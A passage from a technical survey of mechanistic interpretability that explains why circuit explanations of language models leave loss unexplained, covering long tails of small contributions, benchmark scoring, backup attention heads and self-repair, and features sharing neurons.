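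Greenblatt listed several ways interpretability could be useful without explaining 99%, and he had doubts about each. One was to choose tasks on which the two models perform very differently. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation of GPT-4 that reached 40% would be impressive, and no scaling curve would be needed. He expected this to be about as hard as passing 98% on web text, because solving the problems uses so many parts of the model. Another hope was that low percentages on small models represent a larger share of their compute, as the calculations above also suggest, and that the percentages will rise as the methods move to bigger models. But he expected bigger models to be harder to explain. He said he would be very impressed if arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium could be explained well enough to match GPT-2 small when the explanations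 were applied to all components.

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether researchers could explain the missing percentage points. John Wentworth considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard and wanted researchers to keep studying what remained until they met it. Rohin Shah replied that circuits found with existing methods reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model. He guessed that the network itself is messy at that level of precision, and he was not convinced that useful applications require that much precision. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda described interpretability as one useful tool among many, though he had once hoped it would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

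### A degraded copy of the same network

The dispute over 99% rests on the question of how much detail an explanation should cover. A network memorises odd facts as well as learning general rules. If a few dozen web pages quote the same line of obscure fiction, memorising the line lowers the loss even on new text, because the quotation will turn up again. Few people would want a theory of the network to include every such case, so any explanation of a network is given at some level of precision.

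One proposal for setting that level, called natural degradation, replaces the smaller model with a deliberately worsened copy of the original. The researcher picks a higher loss and looks for weights that give this loss while staying close to the trained weights. Many sets of weights meet both conditions, so the method samples one by adding random noise to training steps. The noise should erase whatever takes a lot of information to store but does little to lower the loss, such as memorised quotations, and leave more general mechanisms intact. The method takes more compute than fine-tuning but less than retraining.

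The researcher then repeats the interpretability experiment on copies with different losses. If the explanation leaves the original model with a loss of 3.2 nats, the researcher compares it with the copy that also has a loss of 3.2. If replacing part of that copy according to the explanation raises its loss only slightly, the explanation may be adequate at that level of precision, and the original remainder may consist largely of detail that the copy lacks.

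Earlier training checkpoints also have higher losses, and using them as the reference would take less compute. But networks often learn less general behaviours first and generalise only later, so an early checkpoint may lack the mechanisms that the explanation describes. The argument for the noisy copies is mainly theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that the sampling reliably keeps the general mechanisms of a large language model and discards the rest.

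### When equal losses hide different errors

A scrubbed network and a small model with the same average loss can fail in very different ways. For example, a hypothesis might leave the network untouched on 95% of tokens and reduce it to a uniform guess on a random 5%. In the worked example, this raises the average loss by 5% of 7.8 nats, to 3.39, so the network scores as equivalent to a model trained with 9% of the compute. But such a model would be somewhat worse on many tokens and would lack abilities that the scrubbed network still has 95% of the time.

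The comparison can also make an explanation look better than it is. A scrubbed network may match a small model on average by predicting common words and grammar well, but have lost the rarer ability that made the large model worth studying. One check is to compare the scrubbed network and the small model token by token, or on tasks where the large and small models differ most. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives another reason not to infer too much from a position on the scaling curve. Models trained to predict random walks on graphs, which are much simpler than language, follow power laws that fit nearly as well as those for text.

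Unjustified confidence can also distort the conversion, as it distorted the parenthesis classifier's score. A normally trained small model learns to be less confident where its predictions are less accurate. It would make sense to rescale the network's outputs using separate data before converting a scrubbed loss into compute, and to report the result with and without that correction.

Most circuit hypotheses concern narrow behaviours, for which no scaling curve exists. A curve fitted to ordinary web text can't convert the remainder from Redwood's induction-head experiments, for example, because those experiments covered only selected tokens. Researchers could build a suitable curve by testing a family of models on the same tokens, but the loss on a single skill may fall abruptly at a certain size instead of following a smooth power law. Models across a wide range of sizes would then have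 almost the same loss, and the remainder would not correspond to any one size.

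## Many small contributions from many components

A circuit can leave much of the loss unexplained even if each component outside it has very little effect. A few components may account for much of the model's performance, while thousands of others each contribute too little to notice when researchers ablate them one at a time. If so, the circuit hypothesis is incomplete but otherwise correct.

Such a long tail can run over components or over inputs. In a tail over components, many parts of the network each add a little to the same prediction, so a bigger circuit would recover more of the loss. In a tail over inputs, rare cases have their own mechanisms, which affect the prediction strongly on a few tokens and not at all on the rest. Adding more components to explain the common cases then helps very little, and researchers have to study the rare ones. A tail over components should raise the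 loss slightly on most tokens, while a tail over inputs should raise it sharply on a few. The parroting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found is an example of a tail over inputs.

### How quickly contributions shrink

If 10,000 components make additive contributions to a behaviour and the kth largest contribution is proportional to 1/k, the top 100 components supply about 53% of the total. If the contributions fall faster, in proportion to k^−1.5, the top 100 supply about 93%.

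| Components in the circuit | Share supplied if contributions fall as 1/k | Share supplied if they fall as k^−1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 77% |
| 100 | 53% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 99.7% |

Researchers who correctly identified the top 100 components in each network would leave 47% of the total unexplained in the 1/k network and 7% in the other, even though their work was equally good. To explain 95%, they would need about 6,100 components in the 1/k network and about 180 in the other. The components outside the top 1,000 in the 1/k network together supply 24% of the total, though none supplies more than about 0.01%.

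### Faithfulness against circuit size

Researchers can estimate how long the tail of small contributions is in a real network by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. An algorithm scores every edge by its estimated effect on the behaviour. The researchers keep the highest-scoring edges and give all the others the values they have on a counterfactual input, which resembles the original but has a different right answer. They measure faithfulness, then repeat the test with more edges. Faithfulness climbs quickly and levels off near 1 if the tail is short, but is still climbing when the circuit contains a large part of the network if the tail is long.

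In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured such curves for two versions of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Both versions were the released model trained further on the same text. The standard version was trained in the usual way, while the robust version was also trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings. Both answered more than 99% of the test prompts correctly.

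| Faithfulness reached | Edges needed, standard version | Edges needed, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The graph has 32,491 edges. The standard version needs 3% of them for 85% faithfulness and about half for 95%. Beyond 85%, each five-point gain takes roughly four times as many edges, as in a 1/k tail. But the first 1,000 edges recover more than the 68% that a pure 1/k law would give, so the curve looks like a small group of edges with large effects followed by many with small effects. The figures are coarse because Elimadi tested only certain sizes and reported the first to reach each level.

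Part of the remainder in published circuits exists because researchers choose a faithfulness target below 100%. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the usual target as 80% or more. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. On the standard version's curve, stopping at 85% leaves out 97% of the edges.

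The length of the tail also depends on the unit that researchers count. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares two ways of dividing up the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. Circuits made of individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the dimensions of the layers' outputs. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits are probably smaller because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The layer's output mixes the neurons, so one neuron's contribution spreads over many dimensions and looks like a tail.

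### Benchmark scores that cover every size

Any single circuit size is arbitrary. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore condense the whole curve into two scores. With f(k) as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the scores are

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

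The benchmark estimates both areas from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A high CPR means the method finds components that help the model do the task. A CMD near 0 means the circuits behave like the full model at most sizes, including where some of the full model's components hurt its performance.

With these sizes, the 1/k network in the example has a CMD of about 0.11 and the k^−1.5 network about 0.01. The score is not very sensitive to small circuits, because those with less than 1% of the edges take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with less than 1% of the edges and everything with more, its CMD would also be about 0.01. So the CMD can be close to zero even when every circuit small enough for a person to read leaves a large remainder.

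Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of the best methods in the benchmark, estimates each edge's effect from gradients computed at several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. On indirect object identification, it had CMDs of 0.01 to 0.04 across four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder set of school science questions, the lowest CMD for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

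In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), three teams tested eight further methods on the same benchmark. Some methods averaged the scores of several existing ones. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the training data was resampled. The best new methods reached a CMD of 0.02 for indirect object identification in GPT-2, only slightly better than the earlier 0.03, and no method was clearly best across tasks. The highest CPR on that task was 2.43, so the circuits' average logit difference was more than twice the full model's. This can happen only if some of the omitted edges lower the logit difference, so the tail can contain negative contributions as well as positive ones.

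A slowly rising curve can also come from a poor ranking of edges. When Mueller and colleagues measured each edge's effect directly in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the CMD on indirect object identification was 0.49. Methods that estimated the effects with integrated gradients scored 0.01 or 0.02 on the same model. The network's small contributions were the same in every case, so the difference came from the order in which the methods added edges. The slower direct method may have ranked them worse because it used fewer examples.

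### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* provides some evidence that the task itself doesn't require thousands of small contributions. If it did, any network that performs it well should have a long tail. The researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

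The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit as follows:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, where a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Replace the activation of any node that is off with its average over the pretraining data.
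3. Train the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes that are on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that meets a target loss, normally 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

They then counted edges, defined as nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. At equal task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings needed only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

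### Does the tail come from training or from the task?

The comparison suggests that the tasks don't need most of the edges that dense models use for them. Elimadi's results also suggest this. The robust version needed 2,000 edges for 95% faithfulness, an eighth as many as the standard one, and so did the other three robust models that passed the study's checks. Since the task and architecture were the same, training must have affected the measured tail.

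Other factors could explain part of each difference. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between two retained nodes counts as an edge, so doubling the nodes can quadruple the edges. A 16-fold difference in edges could therefore reflect only about a four-fold difference in nodes. In Elimadi's experiment, adversarial training may have made the robust model respond more smoothly to changes in its inputs. Gradients would then rank its edges more accurately, which would make the tail look shorter than it is.

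Pruning can also hide many small contributions. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measures circuit size in nodes instead of edges. It finds smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But it also finds that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model produces its output, may account for some of the pruned models' performance.

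Suppose the residual stream has length 100, and 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct answer. Their total is 10, a tenth of the stream's length. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes, the total falls to 0.5. But if pruning also shrinks the stream to a length of 5, the total is still a tenth of the length, and after rescaling the model is as confident as before. The circuit then appears to explain the prediction even though it omits 95 of the 100 contributing nodes.

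When the replication reused the intact model's scaling factors, so that pruned models could not gain from this effect, circuits with the same loss became much larger. The smaller circuits had apparently left out some of the tail. The effect may be weaker in OpenAI's own circuits, because the replication set deleted nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to averages. Nobody has yet shown whether the 16-fold difference remains after this correction.

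The tail of small contributions in dense models may be useful to them. According to OpenAI, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. Dense networks may save some of that compute by letting many features share the same neurons, which would also give them weights that exist only as a side effect of sharing. The evidence shows at most that the length of the tail depends on how the network was trained as well as on its task.

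### Rare inputs with their own mechanisms

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, and that the network learns the most useful ones first. In this theory, the frequency at which skills are needed in text follows a power law, so there should be a long tail of skills that each matter for only a small share of inputs.

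If the kth skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+a), and lacking any skill adds the same amount to the loss on each token that needs it, a network that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss roughly proportional to n^−a. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a derivation of this kind and adds that repeating text does not supply new rare skills. The smooth scaling curves in the previous section could then be the sum of many abrupt improvements, each too small to see in the average.

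Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of many separate parity tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether a few specific bits contained an odd number of ones. According to *Position* (2025), a small network learned the tasks in discrete steps that added up to a smooth scaling law.

Later work supports the general picture more than its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests on theoretical grounds that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel instead of one after another. More seriously for interpretability, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that the quanta researchers have extracted from language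 models often do not correspond to recognisable skills. The theory also usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others.

A network that learns a rare skill separately may still use the same components for it as for other skills. Rai and colleagues tested for separate mechanisms more directly, by finding circuits for pairs of variants of the same task and checking whether each circuit worked on the other variant. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B can identify what a given box contains from a list of objects and their boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

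A single faithful circuit can hide such differences. When the same researchers mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they obtained one circuit that worked on both, with a faithfulness of 0.92 and 0.70. The circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's data. But their evidence for separate mechanisms within a task is weaker than the transfer failures alone suggest. The circuits in pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median edge overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Some failures may come from modest changes in which edges made it into the top 5%, so that a tail over components looks like a tail over inputs. (Narrow rules within arithmetic are the subject of a later section.)

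A sufficiently rare mechanism has almost no effect on average loss. Suppose a behaviour matters on one token in 100,000, and scrambling its mechanism raises the loss there by 5 nats, enough to cut the correct token's probability from 90% to 0.6%. The average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats, which is 0.0006% of the 7.8-nat gap between the model and a uniform guess in the earlier example. A hypothesis could miss the behaviour completely and still recover 99.999% of the loss. If such cases occur independently, a test on 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of including none.

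A thousand such mechanisms would together add a measurable 0.05 nats, but researchers could not tell from the average where it came from. Breaking the loss down by type of input can help. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language models in which separating the loss by groups of examples revealed sudden improvements during training that the mean had hidden. Researchers could break down a remainder in the same way, or list the tokens whose loss rises most. Neither approach will reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the test data.

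### Whether separate contributions can be added up

The main objection to the power-law example is that it assumes components don't interact. When two components duplicate each other's work, ablating either one alone has no effect, so both seem to contribute nothing. If the behaviour needs both components, ablating either one destroys it, and their measured contributions add up to 200%. Mueller and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that score edges one at a time, whose scores may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

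The scores of random circuits suggest that the interactions are large. If contributions simply added up, a random half of the edges would recover half of the behaviour on average, a random fifth would recover a fifth, and the CMD would be about 0.5. Across 11 combinations of model and task, the random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The benchmark's formula gives 0.75 if circuits recover nothing at any tested size up to half of the network. Circuits that overshoot the full model could also raise the score, but that is unlikely to explain why so many results fall just below 0.75.

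We would expect this if edges work in chains. A route through three edges carries its information only if all three are present, and a random half of the network's edges includes all three about one time in eight. An edge deep in the tail may therefore add almost nothing to one circuit but much more to another that already contains the rest of its route.

The curves of faithfulness against circuit size are still valid measurements, because each point is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit at once. But the gain from adding edges depends on which edges are already in the circuit, so those edges don't account for a fixed share of the behaviour.

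## Backup pathways and compensation after ablation

When components duplicate each other's work, the loss left unexplained by a circuit hypothesis can be too small or surprisingly large. The table gives the performance left after each ablation in a toy network where two paths, A and B, lead to the output.

| How the paths combine | B ablated | A ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either path alone suffices | 100% | 100% | 0% |
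| A supplies 60% and B 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B acts only when A is missing | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A hypothesis that includes only A recovers 100% of the loss in the first network, even though it omits B. In the second network, it leaves 40% of the loss unexplained. In the third, it describes the intact network correctly, but ablating A doesn't increase the loss, so A looks unimportant. A hypothesis that includes only B would also recover 100% there, although B does nothing while A is working. The first and third rows are identical, so a researcher can only tell these two networks apart by looking at B's output while A is intact.

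The second row is the easiest case, because the test shows that something is missing. Singh and colleagues (2024) reported this kind of redundancy in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, where several induction heads contribute additively. A hypothesis that includes only the strongest head leaves a measurable part of the loss unexplained.

Redundancy can also make the unexplained loss much larger than expected. If two components back each other up, ablating either one alone has little effect, so a researcher may leave both out of the circuit. The final test then removes both at once, so neither can compensate for the other.

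### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known backup pathway is in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model arrives at "Mary" in the earlier example, where Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone an apple. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main route has three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads, working at the second "John", attend to the first one and record that the name has appeared before.
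2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to "John" (the subject, hence the S).
3. Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse of the third step and lower the logit (raw score) of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging reduces the loss when the model is wrong. (A later section covers how such heads can let a false hypothesis pass.)

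To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers ablated all three known ones at once, replacing their activations with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the answer, and the researchers added the eight with the largest direct influence to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, so "backup" describes them less well than the others.

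The full circuit reached 87% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers came closer to the model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Faithfulness alone was therefore no reason to include the backups.

Wang and colleagues introduced a stricter test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit failed when they removed whole classes of heads, because it lacked the model's backups. The full circuit passed that test and a test with random subsets. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers also ran a greedy search for those that made the circuit and the model differ most. It found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even the full circuit was missing something that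 the model could fall back on. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

### How much of the damage later components repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. It compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the output.

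In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally lower the predicted token's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary training text, whereas earlier work had ablated whole layers on one dataset. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, so the ablation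 raised the correct token's logit.

Layer normalisation can produce some of this repair without any backup component. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, so the final layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation makes the scaling 2% larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation alone has repaired 38% of the damage. If the scaling were 6% larger, the logit would rise to 10.07.

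Rushing and Nanda put the share due to normalisation at perhaps 30%, which they called a directional figure. They describe it in one place as a share of self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect, which are different quantities.

Compensation can also repair a logit without repairing the loss. If a rival token has a logit of 9 in the example and the head doesn't affect it, the rescaling raises that logit to 9.18. The correct token's lead falls from 1 to 0.51, almost the same as without the rescaling. A result for single logits can therefore overstate how much compensation shrinks a remainder measured in nats.

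Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to neurons that cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. In over 40% of the cases studied in Llama-7B, a single neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled each other out.

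### Larger models in the same family repair less

A more recent experiment separates these contributions. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect object task and split the result exactly:

fall in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

Released suppression is how much less heads like the negative name movers subtract after ablation. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, these two sources and normalisation together repaired 0.97 logits. The backup response supplied 0.51 and released suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation. This share may be lower than Rushing and Nanda's partly because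 this study used the difference between two logits, which rescaling restores less.

The same researchers compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They calibrated the ablations to remove a similar contribution from each model, then repeated the experiment while holding the suppressing heads and selected backup heads at their original outputs.

| Model | Contribution removed (logits) | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responses held fixed |
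|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models more than compensated for the damage, so their figures are negative. In the three larger models, 54% to 68% of the damage reached the output. A hypothesis that wrongly allowed these heads to be scrambled might therefore leave no unexplained loss in Pythia 410M but a clear amount in Pythia 12B. The last column includes knock-on effects in later layers, so it can exceed the contribution removed.

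Part of the difference comes from suppression. The suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B, so ablation can release less suppression in the larger model. The larger models still have heads that reduce the damage. At 12B, holding the selected backup heads fixed made the damage about 0.30 logits worse, even though the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may cancel when more heads respond, but they did not test this. The trend also appeared in OPT, another model family, though all the prompts came from templates for the same task.

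### Backups that were active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation does not come from "backup" components that activate only when another fails. They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 to −1 rather than simply deleting it. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between the two.

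If later components switched on only when the signal failed, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Within this range they followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = baseline + slope × λ

With a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −1, for example, a neuron lowers the correct verdict's lead by 0.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is neutral. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, although to a researcher who compares only those two points, it seems to have started compensating for the lost signal. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at held-out strengths, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

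The experiment covers one task, and the researchers chose units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the whole network. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The other three did not, so other kinds of backup may also be involved.

Cancellation also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions, and 0 means unrelated ones). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating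 a layer in such a model therefore removes some of the material that the next layer would have removed anyway.

### Why networks compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could favor backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. More speculatively, they suggested that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors robustness. The layer-to-layer corrections are also evidence against a simple link, because they are absent from GPT-2 and Phi, the two families whose designs include dropout according to Patrawala and colleagues. That paper connects the absence to dropout only tentatively.

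Another account is that layers refine a guess step by step. Many heads can then do the same job, and each does it only if the residual stream shows that it has not been done. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this idea. The backup name movers sometimes move names in more general text without any ablation, and they also start to do so when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. However, informal observation suggested that previous-token heads and induction heads did not have such backups, which counts against the idea.

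Copy suppression explains some repair without backup components. Suppressing heads attend to whichever token the model is about to predict and reduce its logit, so they subtract less when the prediction weakens. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the intermediate layers and then falls. Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression develops to correct this overshoot. Suppression and the overshoot broadly grow together during training, which is consistent with the proposal but doesn't show that one causes the other.

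Normalisation produces repair as a side effect of its arithmetic, but how much of the repair it accounts for depends on the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues attributed to normalisation at most 4.5% of the response they examined. They mostly replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

These accounts are compatible, and evidence suggests that each explains some of the repair. Further training can also change how much self-repair occurs. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily as the model was fine-tuned on the indirect object task, then shifted abruptly.

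### What sufficiency tests miss and joint ablation reveals

A sufficiency test, such as a faithfulness measurement, detects a missing path whose contribution adds to the circuit's, but not a duplicate of a path already in the circuit or a backup that is inactive while the circuit works. Circuit searches have the same limitation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows that a search that corrupts one edge at a time in an intact run finds paths whose contributions add up and paths that are needed together, but overlooks paths that can replace each other.

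The opposite procedure starts from a corrupted run and restores edges. Restoring either of two interchangeable paths brings the behaviour back, so this search finds both. But it misses paths that work only together. Edges that only this search finds are therefore candidates for redundancy, but the two searches must use matching thresholds, or ordinary additive edges will be misclassified.

Compensation can occur inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so lowering one position's weight raises the others, and the output hardly changes if those positions carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) finds that this causes gradient-based methods to assign low importance to influential attention scores.

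A more direct check is to ablate components separately and then together:

joint excess = damage from ablating both − damage from A alone − damage from B alone

In the toy network, the excess is 100 points if either path suffices or if B is a dormant backup, zero if the paths' contributions add, and −100 if the output needs both paths. With three interchangeable paths, every pairwise test gives zero, so researchers have to remove all three to see the effect.

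Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied this idea to GPT-2 small. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They then ranked every head except the name movers by how much more its ablation mattered once the name movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not only on how much damage removing them did.

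The 94% partly reflects agreement with the original procedure, since Wang and colleagues had also picked the backups by their influence after removing the name movers. The logit difference fell sharply when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, which is a stronger result. Adding those heads to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. Researchers must also know the main circuit before they can use the method, and anything missing from that circuit may hide further backups.

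Not every circuit seems to have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the selected circuit from each of four models and repeated the same search on what was left. The best replacements had faithfulness close to zero. The search could still have missed a backup spread over a very large number of edges, or one that shows up only on different data or with a different measure.

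## Features that share neurons, and the interference they cause

Circuit hypotheses usually divide a network into neurons, heads and layers, but a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Several features then have to share each neuron, which researchers call superposition. Sharing can leave loss unexplained in two ways. First, ablating a neuron to remove one feature also damages the others that use it. Second, features that share a neuron interfere with each other when they are active together. This interference is part of the intact network's computation, but a hypothesis that covers only the features themselves omits it.

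### Two features on one neuron

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a toy model that they could solve exactly. In its simplest version there are two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to compute

y = a·x₁² + b·x₂²

with a single neuron that squares its input:

output = (c·x₁ + d·x₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂ + e

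The task needs the first two terms. The third is the interference, which is zero unless both features are active.

Suppose a and b are both 1. The network can use the neuron for one feature and ignore the other, or it can share the neuron between them. By the paper's loss formula, the lowest mean squared error is k − 1 if the network ignores one feature and 4(k − 1)/(k + 1) if both features share the neuron. Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which is large for features that are rarely active. Sharing gives a lower error whenever k exceeds 3.

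If each feature is 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 or −10 on the rest, k is 100. A constant guess has an error of 198, a neuron used for one feature has an error of 99, and a shared neuron has an error of 3.92. Most of the shared neuron's error, 3.84 of the 3.92, comes from the one input in 10,000 on which both features are active. The correct output is then 200, but the neuron gives about 392 if the features have the same sign and about 0 if they have opposite signs.

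With more features, the most important ones each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. At a kurtosis of 100, the features that share dimensions can differ in importance by a factor of about 50. Scherlis and colleagues assumed that features are independent, and correlated features would interfere more often.

### Removing one feature damages another

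To measure how much the toy network relies on x₁, a researcher might fix the neuron's output at its average. This raises the error from 3.9 to 198. Removing x₁ alone would have raised it only to 99, so about half of the damage comes from losing x₂. In a larger network, a researcher must either keep a shared neuron, along with everything it does for other features, or scramble it and lose part of the behaviour under study.

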